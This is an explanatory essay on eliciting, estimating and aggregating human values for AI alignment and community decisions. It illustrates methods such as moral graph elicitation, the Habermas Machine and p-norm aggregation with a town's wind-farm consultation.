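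Asking people might also help by leading them to change their choices or explain them better. The simulation couldn't test this, because the agent would have to talk to real participants while the consultation was still open.

### Learning from comparisons and demonstrations

The value-option matrix records only whether a value is relevant to an option. If the council can also score how well each option serves each value, it can use a person's choices between pairs of options to estimate how much weight she gives each value.

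Suppose the wind farm again scores 0.9 on low cost and 0.2 on landscape, and the rooftop panels 0.5 and 0.7. A resident cares only about these two values and gives cost a weight of *w* and landscape a weight of 1 − *w*. If she prefers the panels, then

0.5*w* + 0.7(1 − *w*) > 0.9*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*),

so *w* must be below about 0.56. The council then offers her a smaller wind farm beside the motorway, which scores 0.8 on cost and 0.4 on landscape. If she prefers it to the panels, *w* must be above 0.50. Two answers have narrowed her weight for cost to between 50 and 56 per cent, without asking her to put a number on anything.

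The precision of the estimate depends on the scores. If she likes the look of turbines, the landscape scores are wrong for her and so is the estimate. The estimate also assumes that she made no mistakes. To allow for mistakes, researchers can use the same noisy-choice model as before, in which she is more likely, but not certain, to choose the option she prefers.

A *demonstration* is a record of what someone does over a series of steps, such as the roads a driver takes to work. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a method for finding a reward function that the observed behaviour would maximise. Many reward functions usually fit, so researchers add criteria to choose among them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that rewards learned from human behaviour or feedback generally have no explicit link to named values. For example, an agent might imitate a driver well even if nobody can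 tell whether she cares about speed or safety.

Their 2026 method therefore gives each value its own reward. It learns from comparisons and demonstrations how well actions serve each value and how much weight each agent gives it. The method makes another normative assumption, that the agent acts mainly on its values.

The method was tested in two simulations. One involves firefighters and makes it especially hard to learn how well actions serve each value. The other involves choosing routes on a road network based on Shanghai's, where the values are correlated, making an agent's weights harder to learn. If every cheap energy plan also protected the landscape, for example, a resident's choices couldn't show which of the two she cared about. To find out, the council would have to offer her a cheap plan that spoiled the landscape. The simulations don't show how well the method would work with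 people who forget things, rush or take wrong turnings.

### Estimating values from a person's writing

A language model can also estimate someone's ranking from what she has written. For the Súdwest-Fryslân comments, Liscio and colleagues used RobBERT, a Dutch model from 2020 that is tiny by today's standards, to label reasons. Its micro F1 was 0.64. They then ran the combined method on its labels and compared the resulting rankings with those based on the annotators' labels. The average Kemeny distance was only 1.88 out of 20, although the results varied widely between people.

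The rankings were closer than the labelling errors might suggest, partly because the combined method also uses people's points, which the model doesn't have to interpret. But this measures agreement with annotators, not with what the residents would say about themselves. To test a model against self-report, researchers could give it a person's comments, have it answer the portrait questionnaire on her behalf, and compare its answers with hers.

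Such a test would need a demanding baseline, because people in many countries rank the basic values in broadly similar ways. In 2012, people in 29 countries rated making their own decisions 4.83 out of 6 on average, but being rich only 3.10, according to GESIS. A model that had read nothing by a resident could guess that she cared more about independence than wealth and usually be right. To show it learned something from her comments, it would have to beat a guess based on the average person, or correctly predict which of two residents cares more about a given value.

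The correlations of 0.44 to 0.70 between Schwartz's two questionnaires are a fairer standard than perfect agreement, since people don't fully agree with their own answers a few weeks later. If a model's estimates from a person's writing had a correlation of 0.6 with that person's questionnaire answers, the model would do about as well as a second questionnaire. A low correlation would be harder to interpret, because a resident's comments on turbines may accurately reflect her priorities for energy policy even if these differ from her priorities in the rest of her life.

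## Helping people reflect and deliberate

Estimating a resident's ranking assumes that she has one. She may never have compared a lower bill with an open view, because nothing has ever made her choose between them. If the council asks, she will probably answer, but she may be working out the answer as she goes, and the question can influence where she ends up. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff put this doubt in the title of a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*

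### Uncovering values or forming them

On one view, people already have values and a good question uncovers them. If the wording changes the answer, that is an error, so researchers should influence people as little as possible. Most methods for estimating values from behaviour are based on this view. Liscio and colleagues point out that inverse reinforcement learning, for example, assumes people are aware of their own reward functions.

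On another view, people form at least some of their values while thinking and talking about a decision. Kenter, Reed and Fazey (2016), in *The Deliberative Value Formation model*, apply this view to ecosystem services, the benefits people get from nature, such as clean water. They start from the increasingly common argument that people don't have ready-made values for such complex goods and need to deliberate and learn to form them. Their model uses social psychology to explain how this happens. It separates transcendental values, the broad principles people carry between situations, from contextual values, which concern the worth of a particular thing. For example, a resident who has always cared about fairness may still need to work out what it means for a wind farm.

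If residents already have a ranking, the council should keep its questions neutral and treat a changed answer as a sign of poor measurement. If they are still forming one, the council should give them information, time and arguments from several sides, and a changed answer may mean that they have learned something. Leaving a resident alone with a questionnaire isn't neutral in this case, because she will rely on whatever she happened to read that morning.

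Both views are probably right about some values. A person's general priorities can be fairly stable even if she has no opinion on how many euros a landscape is worth. The council could therefore keep residents' rankings from both before and after they reflect. Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, work this way. A random sample of people answers questions, reads balanced material, discusses it, and answers again.

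The second set of answers can't simply replace the first. If 150 of the town's 10,000 residents deliberate and change their minds, their new ranking may no longer represent the 9,850 who didn't take part. The council has to decide whether it wants to know what residents think now or what they might think after a weekend of discussion.

### Photographs and stories

People often find it easier to reflect on scenes from their own lives than on abstract values. In 2009, Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche objected to starting from a list of values and used photographs to start the conversation instead. Pommeranz, Detweiler and colleagues compared photographs with a questionnaire in *Elicitation of situated values* (2011). They asked six people to spend a week photographing what mattered to them, with at least five pictures from work and five from their free time. Participants labelled the pictures in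 their own words, filled in Schwartz's portrait questionnaire, and then explained each picture in an interview.

The pictures led people to mention things that a questionnaire would miss. One senior manager had photographed a traffic jam because he welcomed the chance to relax alone in the car with his music. Another man, who had recently started a business, said he had refused two contracts that didn't fit its philosophy, although he needed clients.

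Most values came up in the labels, the interviews and the questionnaire, though the researchers had to decide which of Schwartz's values each label belonged to. Universalism was an exception, since four people's questionnaires showed that they held it but only one of them hinted at it when talking about his pictures. They may have overstated their concern for nature and strangers, or that concern may be hard to photograph. Pommeranz and colleagues also asked participants what the pictures had left out. The council should ask this too, since a resident can photograph her view of the lake but not the turbines that might be built in front of it.

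The photographs revealed little about how participants ranked their values. Participants talked easily about what they liked, but few mentioned giving up one thing for another. One exception was a man who had left a job 20 minutes from home for a less convenient one he expected to enjoy more. Pommeranz and colleagues proposed a phone app and a website to guide people through this kind of reflection.

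Stories can introduce the missing trade-offs. Pommeranz and colleagues describe a system for detecting falls in nursing homes. To protect residents' privacy, it showed carers and relatives a virtual model of the room instead of camera images. But the designers had overlooked the moral burden on relatives, who could check the room at any hour. They might have noticed this problem if they had read a short story about a daughter who wakes at 3 a.m. and wonders whether to look. The story could also have led residents to consider how much privacy they would give up to be safer.

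The writer of a story decides which trade-off the reader sees. A story about a family that can't pay its energy bill will favour cheap energy, so the council should pair it with one about a family that lives beside the turbines. Some people express themselves better without words. Arzberger and colleagues gave their workshop participants images to use as metaphors.

### A dialogue that suggests reasons

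Skilled interviewers are expensive, so researchers have tried using language models to guide people's reflection. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that learns what one person means by a value and then judges an agent's behaviour on that person's behalf. In the first study, 21 people watched a simple game in which four agents each owned an orchard. The participants decided whether one agent was behaving respectfully as it collected apples and rubbish.

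The procedure has four steps:

1. Software groups recordings of the game by similarity and shows the participant a typical one from each group. She explains whether the agent is being respectful.
2. A language model guesses which features of the behaviour she is using and suggests others. She replies that they matter or that they don't, and can go back if she has changed her mind.
3. The model judges further recordings, and the software asks her about the one it is least certain of.
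4. The model then judges new recordings, using the whole conversation as its guide.

To measure uncertainty in the third step, the software uses the probabilities *p* and *q* that the model gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful":

*U* = 1 − |*p* − *q*|

A recording with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9. One with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has an uncertainty of only 0.1, so the participant's time is better spent on the first.

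Participants meant very different things by respect. They used 12 features of the agent's behaviour between them. One person considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven features. Only one pair of participants used exactly the same set.

In a second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when it might harm either passengers or pedestrians. The table shows how often each method matched their judgements of cases it hadn't learned from. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

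| | Respect in the game | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 9 |
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| The same kind of network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue improved accuracy in both studies. The second study had nine participants, so the size of its improvement is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 27 percentage points. Ordinary training did much better in the car study, where participants agreed with each other more. Pooling everyone's labels worked almost as well there as using one person's, but it failed completely in the study of respect.

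Blair and colleagues stress that their system needs few examples, only four per person in the first study and six in the second. But the dialogues took about 18 minutes on average in the car study. At the speed participants worked, they could have labelled 30 cases in about seven minutes. If the council only wants to predict residents' judgements, asking them to label more cases may sometimes be a better use of their time than a conversation.

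The conversation also led several participants to revise their definition of respect after the model suggested features they hadn't considered, though at least one kept the original definition. If people form values through reflection, the system was helping them do so. However, participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so the higher accuracy could mean that the model had learned more about their views, or that they had moved towards what it suggested. To separate these explanations, researchers could have people label some cases before the dialogue as well, and give different people different suggestions.

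The participants all came from one university and were under 40. The system ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old in 2025. A newer model might understand people better but might also influence them more.

### From a slogan to a moral graph

Blair and colleagues left open how to combine the views of people who define a value differently. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) presents moral graph elicitation and reports a trial of it in the United States. The procedure helps people state their values and then has them compare other people's.

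Each participant picks a hard question that someone might ask a chatbot. One comes from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and another from a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework. A GPT-4 chatbot then asks the participant what a good reply should take into account. Many participants begin with a slogan or a rule. The chatbot might then ask what good thing the rule protects, when they last lived by it, or what someone they admire would pay attention to.

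Klingefjord and colleagues use "value" to mean an answer to that last kind of question. They define it as a set of things that a person attends to when choosing and considers part of living well, rather than just a means to an end. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check whether it is open, which is just a means to an end, and whether it is intimate enough for a real conversation, which expresses a value.

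This definition is much narrower than "an abstract aim", and it splits familiar values into several. Klingefjord's (2024) talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* described three people who all care about honesty. One notices how a statement feels in his body as he makes it. Another considers whether listeners might read more into her words than she intended, and a third tries to justify his statements with rigorous methods. The software writes each person's value on a card, which the person can edit. In the trial, 97 per cent of participants arrived at a card.

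GPT-4 then groups related cards and writes stories in which someone moves from one value to another. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person became wiser. Here, *wiser* means that once someone has learned to choose by the new value, she no longer needs the old one in that context, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against other concerns. If most participants say yes, the software draws an arrow from the old value to the new one. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph.

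#### A graph with three values

Suppose the town's residents produce three cards about how to choose an energy plan, and most readers accept two moves between them. One goes from *lowest price* to *affordable for everyone*, because a low price mattered mainly for people who struggle to pay. The other goes from *affordable for everyone* to *shared burdens*, which balances money against other losses.

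| Card | What the person attends to | Arrows in | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | The total cost of the plan | 0 | 0.18 |
| Affordable for everyone | What the poorest households could pay | 1 | 0.34 |
| Shared burdens | Who loses most, in money or surroundings, and what would make up for it | 1 | 0.47 |

The scores come from PageRank, the formula that Google first used to rank web pages. It models a reader who starts at a random card. On each move, she has an 85 per cent chance of following an arrow and a 15 per cent chance of jumping to a random card. If a card has no outgoing arrow, she always jumps. A card's score is the share of time she spends on it in the long run.

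The last two cards have one arrow each, so a simple count would tie them. PageRank puts *shared burdens* first because its arrow comes from a card that readers consider wiser than another. The method can therefore use judgements from people who never compared *shared burdens* with *lowest price*.

#### What the trial found

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 people representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. The process took participants a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. The arrows formed only one small loop, in which each value was supposedly wiser than the one before it. The researchers ignored the loop's arrows when calculating the scores.

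About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process. After seeing one value that others had judged wiser than their own and one that others had judged less wise, a similar share thought their value had ended up in a fair position. Three quarters gained respect for the other participants. These ratings were higher than those from two comparison exercises on Polis, one of which repeated the consultation behind Collective Constitutional AI.

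The researchers also wanted to know whether people with relevant experience would influence the result without anyone appointing them as experts. In 60 conversations, a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these was "informed autonomy", which appeared in about 13 of them (22 per cent). It rose towards the top of the PageRank list as more participants' judgements came in, but slipped slightly when the researchers only counted votes. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only one value on one question.

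High ratings also don't show that a model trained on the graph would give better advice. Klingefjord and colleagues had not finished training one when they published. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which they wrote with others, argues more broadly that richer descriptions of values should guide institutions as well as AI systems. That argument does not replace a test of whether people prefer such a model's answers.

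### Who decides what is wiser

The designers' ethical views affect the result. Klingefjord and colleagues take their idea of wisdom from the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang, and they treat most conflicts between values as illusory. They think people often mistake a slogan for a value or have different situations in mind.

Someone who starts the interview with "Abortion is murder" may end up with a card about helping a girl find people with more life experience to talk to. They may agree with the whole card and still believe that abortion kills a child. The graph leaves this belief out because the belief is a claim about what is true or forbidden, not something the person attends to when giving advice. The disagreement could then disappear from the result even though nobody changed their mind.

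The trial offers some evidence against this worry. Participants whose first messages sounded ideological were as likely as others to agree that their values expressed what they cared about. But a card can express something a person cares about while leaving out what she cares about most.

The stories are a more practical problem. The researchers had GPT-4 write them so that each change would look like a gain in wisdom, which makes it easier for participants to apply the definition but harder to disagree. Suppose a persuasive story reversed the second arrow in the town's graph, so that it led from *shared burdens* back to *affordable for everyone*. The affordable card would then score 0.57, and *shared burdens* would fall from first place to joint last, with 0.21. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that its effect needs more study. A simple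 test would be to show half the participants a story in the opposite direction. If most people approved of both moves, the ranking would depend on which story they were shown.

These problems don't make the method arbitrary, since any ranking needs some standard and this one is public. Anybody can look at an arrow, see who supported it and argue about it. The council could replace "Did this person become wiser?" with "Which of these should count for more here?" and compare the two graphs. If they differed, the council shouldn't describe the first graph as simply the residents' values.

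### The Habermas Machine

Participants in a moral graph study read about other people's values but never discuss them together. But according to Liscio and colleagues, discussion on unmoderated platforms is often poor because it becomes polarised and leaves people out. Human moderators with AI support can improve it, though a large consultation would need many of them.

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who based his theory of democracy on reasoned discussion. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 participants. Small groups in Britain considered divisive issues such as immigration, the minimum wage and universal childcare.

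Each member of a group first writes an opinion. A language model then drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model, trained on people's earlier ratings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these predictions to select a statement. The members read it and write criticisms, which the system uses to draft and select a revised version.

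For example, five residents might all accept the statement "The town should build turbines where they disturb the fewest people." One then objects that this could put every turbine beside the same few farms. The group's revised statement might address this concern by adding that no neighbourhood should have more than one site.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The mediators were other participants who had taken on the role, so the comparison doesn't show that the machine can outperform a trained professional. A preference of 56 per cent is only modestly above an even split, though just matching human mediators would be impressive for software that can work with thousands of groups at once.

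People's opinions moved closer together after the mediated discussion. Tessler and colleagues found no such change when participants only read each other's opinions, so the effect seems to depend on the mediation. They reported that the successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position, and that the main results held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample.

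Agreement isn't always an improvement, because people can easily approve a vague statement, and the system's designers trained it to maximise the group's approval. All five residents might endorse "Everyone should pay a fair share" and still disagree about what each household owes. Participants' clarity ratings suggest that this wasn't a general problem in the experiments, but the council should still follow each statement with a concrete choice. It should also ask people individually how they rank their values.

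*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical results but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democracy. In the experiments, people wrote to a machine that wrote back to the group. They could reach an agreement without answering each other's objections directly or learning to trust each other. This matters in a town, where the same people may have to live beside the turbines together for 20 years. A council could use the machine to prepare a draft and then have residents meet to discuss it.

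Researchers still know little about how well such systems work outside experiments like this one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that there has been relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation, despite much speculation and many demonstrations.

### What people would want if they knew more

If some reflection improves an answer, more reflection might improve it further. Philosophers have described what reflection might lead to if nothing cut it short.

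In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls called the end point of this kind of reflection *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts with judgements she is confident in and looks for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever seems less convincing, and continues until her principles and judgements agree. For example, a resident might start from the principle that the town should choose the cheapest plan. She then realises this would put the whole burden on 200 neighbours, which seems unfair, so she changes the principle to the cheapest plan that compensates anyone it harms. But this would also entitle a man to compensation because he dislikes his neighbour's solar panels. She doesn't accept that, so she narrows what counts as harm.

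Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* applies a similar idea to humanity and has an AI work out the answer. He describes it, in a line quoted by Klingefjord and colleagues, as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". The AI would also imagine that people were closer to who they wish they were and had grown up further together. It would act on the wishes that converge under these conditions.

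The appeal is that such an agent wouldn't be bound by people's present mistakes. A resident who opposes turbines only because she wrongly believes they cause cancer would presumably want the AI to correct for that. But nobody can check what she would have wanted after a thousand years of thought. Klingefjord and colleagues object that the approach treats people as black boxes whose wishes an AI has to simulate. They would rather record what people care about now, in a form others can inspect, and let people revise it.

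Another objection is that there may be no single answer to find. Suppose a resident first hears that a shared heating network works only if nearly every household joins. She accepts that the town may require people to join, and when someone later argues that her home is her own business, she finds this selfish. If she had heard that argument first, she might have accepted that households may refuse, and the network would have seemed intrusive. Either way, her beliefs end up consistent and she has no reason to revise them.

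Starting points can have the same effect. Two people who follow Rawls's procedure perfectly can reach different equilibria if they start with different judgements, and each will think the other's equilibrium is mistaken. In the moral graph trial, the software chose stories about values similar to each participant's own, so participants mostly judged shifts between values close to the ones they started with.

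The order of arguments seems to influence even people with a lot of practice at evaluating them. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgements, and even which general principles they endorsed afterwards. In their 2015 follow-up, order still had an effect when they encouraged participants to reflect. These were short exercises, so much longer reflection might still remove the effect.

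Yudkowsky's proposal partly allows for this, because the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes converge. This makes the AI more cautious, but it might have nothing to recommend on the questions that divide a town. Requiring convergence also doesn't help if the extrapolations agree only because the AI presented the arguments to everyone in the same order.

The council can test for this on a small scale by varying the order in which residents hear the arguments. Suppose it randomly assigns residents to two groups, and 60 per cent of those who hear the argument for control over one's home first rank that value highest, compared with 40 per cent of those who hear it last. If the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the order caused the 20-point difference. The council should then report both figures and treat the question as unsettled.

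## Estimating and combining the values of a community

The council now has an estimated ranking of values for each resident who took part in its consultation. To turn these rankings into a view it can treat as the town's, it has to account for the residents who didn't take part, and then combine rankings that conflict.

### Surveys and reweighting

The most reliable way to learn what a population values is to ask a random sample of it. Researchers do this across Europe for the European Social Survey and the European Values Study, so the results include people who would never join a consultation. But a national sample usually has too few residents of any one town to estimate that town's values. The Netherlands has about 18 million people, so a random sample of 1,500 would include, on average, fewer than one resident of a town of 10,000.

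The council could draw its own random sample of, say, 400 residents. Its percentages would usually be within 5 points of the true figures, but only about eight of those residents would live near the proposed wind farm. To learn more about the neighbours, the council could instead interview 100 of them and 300 other residents. To calculate totals for the town, it would then count each neighbour's answer as representing 2 people and each other resident's answer as representing about 33.

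Open consultations need correcting too, because the people who take part are rarely typical of the community. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) gives the example of Paris, where residents vote on how to spend part of the city's budget. The process has a reputation as one of the most successful of its kind, but its 137,622 participants in 2023 were only about 6.5 per cent of the population. Some studies suggest that participants in such votes tend to be wealthier than average.

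Suppose 40 per cent of the town's adults are under 45, but only 200 of the 1,000 participants are. Among the participants, 60 per cent of the younger ones and 30 per cent of the older ones put low cost first, which makes 36 per cent overall. To match the town, the council counts each younger participant 0.40/0.20 = 2 times and each older one 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 times. The estimate rises to 42 per cent but becomes less precise, because 1,000 answers counted this unevenly give about the same precision as 800 counted equally.

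Reweighting assumes that the younger people who took part think like the younger people who didn't. If opponents of the turbines were more likely to take part at every age, they would still be overrepresented after reweighting. The council can correct only for characteristics it knows about the whole town, such as age and district, and there is no town-wide record of who supports the turbines.

A good estimate of the whole population's values can also make up for an unrepresentative vote. Abia and colleagues describe earlier work by Serramia and co-authors, who chose projects for a city budget using both the participants' votes and a value system representing society. The resulting budgets largely satisfied both participants and non-participants.

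### Values in a community's own posts

Researchers can also study what members of a community write to each other. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (Borenstein et al., 2024) trained one classifier to find Schwartz's ten values in Reddit posts and another to judge whether a post was for or against them. It applied both to more than six million posts from about 12,000 communities. Posts in a vegan forum and a forum for abolishing the monarchy were strongly negative about conformity. Forums about more conservative US states tended to show more support for traditional values, which suggests that the labels contain some real information.

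Borenstein and co-authors stress that they studied the communities themselves and did not measure their members' cultural backgrounds. This is an important limit for a council that wants to use the town's online forum. Someone who posts 100 times has as much influence on the total as 100 people who each post once, and most residents may never post. Counting each author once would correct for frequent posters but would still leave out residents who never post.

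Errors by the detector distort the totals as well, though a council that knows the error rates can partly undo this. Let *p* be the true share of sentences that appeal to a value, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate. The detector labels a share *q* of all sentences:

*q* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

The detector in the earlier humility example has a recall of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, so it would label 1.16 per cent of sentences when the true share is only 0.2 per cent. The formula corrects the estimate to (0.0116 − 0.01) / (0.8 − 0.01), or about 0.2 per cent.

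For rare values, the correction works only if the council knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. It would estimate a value's share at 0.33 per cent if it believed the rate was 0.9 per cent, but at only 0.08 per cent if it believed the rate was 1.1 per cent. To measure a rate of 1 per cent to within 0.1 percentage points, annotators would have to check about 38,000 sentences that don't appeal to the value, far more than most towns will ever receive. The same uncertainty hardly matters for a common value. If the true share is 8.6 per cent, the estimates range only from 8.5 to 8.7 per cent.

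Comparisons between communities are riskier still, because a detector can make more mistakes in one than in another. Suppose a value appears in 0.2 per cent of sentences in each of two forums, but the detector's false-alarm rate is 1 per cent in the first and 2 per cent in the second, because members of the second joke a lot. A researcher who applied the 1 per cent rate to both would conclude that the value appeared seven times as often in the second forum. Each community therefore needs its own hand-labelled sample.

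### Language models as stand-in respondents

Interviewing people is slow, so some researchers have language models answer surveys instead. The researcher describes a person to the model, such as a retired woman in a Frisian village, and asks how she would answer. A council could get 10,000 answers this way in an afternoon.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions from a large American election survey. Its average answers were close to the real ones, but its answers varied less than people's do, and the relationships between answers and personal characteristics were often wrong. The results also changed with small changes to the prompt, and when the same prompt was repeated over three months.

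*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) explains why language models can misrepresent the groups they speak for. Training rewards a model for producing likely text, so it tends to repeat a group's most typical answer. Much of its training text also describes groups from the outside, so its answers can reflect what outsiders think of a group. Wang et al. compared the answers of four models with those of 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities and found both problems. Changing the prompts reduced the harm but didn't remove it.

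Flattening is especially damaging when the aim is to combine conflicting values. Suppose 60 per cent of the town's older residents put landscape first and 40 per cent put low cost first. A model that answers "landscape" 95 times out of 100 would identify the majority's priority but hide most of the disagreement, so the council might think that a single ranking suited nearly all older residents.

Models predict people's answers better when they know more about each person. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) gave a model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The model then predicted their answers to a well-known survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng et al., 2025), which covered 19 studies and 164 outcomes, found an average correlation of only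 about 0.2 between people's answers and those of their simulated twins. The twins' answers again varied too little. They were also more accurate for people who were educated, well paid and politically moderate, but a council most needs help estimating the values of the people its consultations usually miss.

These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be better at simulating residents. But a model that needs a two-hour interview with each person can't replace interviews. Simulated residents are more useful for testing a questionnaire before real residents see it.

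### Finding the nearest common value system

Suppose the council now has good estimates for all its residents. The most developed method for combining whole value systems comes from Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*. It treats each person's value system as a point and looks for the group value system that is closest to all the points. For the weight that people give to a single value, it chooses the group weight *x* that minimises

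*U*ₚ = (Σᵢ *s*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *x*|ᵖ)^(1/*p*),

where *x*ᵢ is person *i*'s weight and *s*ᵢ is how much influence the council gives that person. With several values, the sum also runs over all of them. The method then does the same for people's judgements of how each option serves each value.

The number *p* determines how much large distances matter compared with small ones. In this example, three residents with equal influence give landscape weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9.

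| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 | *p* = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group weight | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| What it is | the median | the average | halfway between the extremes |
| Sum of the three distances | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Largest distance | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Group weight if the third resident claims 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

With *p* = 1, the group weight minimizes the total distance to the residents, but it is far from the third resident. Raising *p* moves the group weight towards him and away from the other two. When *p* is infinite, the group weight minimizes the largest distance to any resident.

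The last row shows what happens if the third resident exaggerates. The median doesn't move, because he was already above it. The average moves by a third of his exaggeration, and the midpoint by half. In a town of 10,000, one person's exaggeration of 0.1 would change the average by only 0.00001, but if that person had the highest weight, it would still move the midpoint by 0.05. Liscio and colleagues warned in 2023 that a single false report can significantly affect the result when *p* is infinite. However, the median also ignores how strongly the third resident really feels, since it would still be 0.30 if he honestly gave landscape a weight of 0.35.

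### Results from two surveys

In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) applied the rule to 795 residents from the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân. The table gives each value's position in the combined ranking, where 1 is first.

| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 | *p* = 10 | *p* = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 2.00 | 2.14 | 2.74 | 3.00 |
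| Nature and landscape | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.89 | 3.00 |
| Leadership | 3.00 | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.00 |
| Cooperation | 3.00 | 2.90 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Self-determination | 3.00 | 2.91 | 2.99 | 3.00 |

As *p* rises, every value moves towards the middle of the ranking. At infinity all five tie, as they must whenever each value has at least one resident who ranks it first and another who ranks it last. Moving from *p* = 1 to infinity brought the group's ranking closer to the most distant residents. The largest gap between a resident's position for a value and the group's fell from three places to two, while the average gap rose by at most 8 per cent. However, a five-way tie gives a municipality no basis for prioritising one value over another.

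Lera-Leri and colleagues also combined the residents' value-option matrices, the tables that show which values are relevant to each option. The results were even less useful. With *p* = 1, a cell in the group's table is 1 only if more than half of the residents have a 1 there. The highest share was 45 per cent, for leadership as a reason for the municipality to take charge, so the group's table contained only zeros. With *p* = ∞, every cell was 0.5. An agent that scored the six options with either table would give them all the same score.

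Only the averages (*p* = 2) showed that 45 per cent of residents linked leadership to the first option and 40 per cent linked self-determination to letting inhabitants generate their own energy. The averages also imply that a typical resident had fewer than three 1s among 30 cells. The combined estimation method described earlier left about 16 for the same consultation, so the researchers seem to have built the two sets of tables differently. With more 1s in the tables, *p* = 1 would probably not have produced only zeros.

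The second test used the European Values Study. For each of 34 countries, Lera-Leri and colleagues used the share of people who called religion important as the weight for religiosity, and the remaining share as the weight for "permissiveness". This is a crude measure, since someone can be unreligious and strict. The table shows the combined weight for religiosity. A weight above 0.5 means that religiosity ranks above permissiveness.

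| | Every country counts equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| *p* = 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| *p* = 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| *p* = ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, the combined result for Europe favours permissiveness at *p* = 2 and religiosity at *p* = 3. Both columns end at 0.58 because population has no effect when *p* is infinite. That figure is halfway between Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22, so Germany's figure could change to anything between those two without affecting the result.

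The effect of a given *p* also depends on the data. For the Dutch rankings, the result was equally far from the two extremes at about *p* = 3, and practically the same as at infinity once *p* passed 13. For the European weights, it reached that point at about *p* = 6. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore advise decision-makers to plot the results for a range of *p* before choosing one. The council should also publish that plot, because otherwise somebody could pick the *p* that gives the answer they want.

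### Are the labels "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" earned?

Lera-Leri and colleagues follow González-Pachón and Romero in calling *p* = 1 utilitarian and *p* = ∞ egalitarian. They do so because *p* = 1 minimises the total distance, much as a utilitarian maximises total welfare, while *p* = ∞ helps the person furthest away, much as Rawls gave priority to the worst-off.

Both labels depend on treating distance from the group's values as a loss of welfare, but that distance is a poor measure of the loss. A resident whose priorities match the town's exactly may still end up living beside a turbine, while someone who disagrees with the town about everything may hardly notice the result.

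Even if distance did measure welfare, a utilitarian would not have to choose *p* = 1. If being twice as far from the group's values is four times as bad, minimising the total loss gives the average, which is the *p* = 2 result. With *p* = 1, the result reliably follows the majority. If 51 residents give landscape a weight of 0 and 49 give it a weight of 1, the result is 0. A utilitarian would reject that result on learning that the 49 would suffer far more from it than the 51 would gain.

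The egalitarian label is harder to defend. The rule with *p* = ∞ favours whoever has the most unusual priorities, who could be the owner of the turbine company. The poorest household in town gets no special protection if its priorities are ordinary. Rawls was concerned with people who have the worst prospects in life, not people whose opinions are far from everyone else's. It would be more accurate to say that raising *p* shifts the result from the majority's priorities towards those of the outliers.

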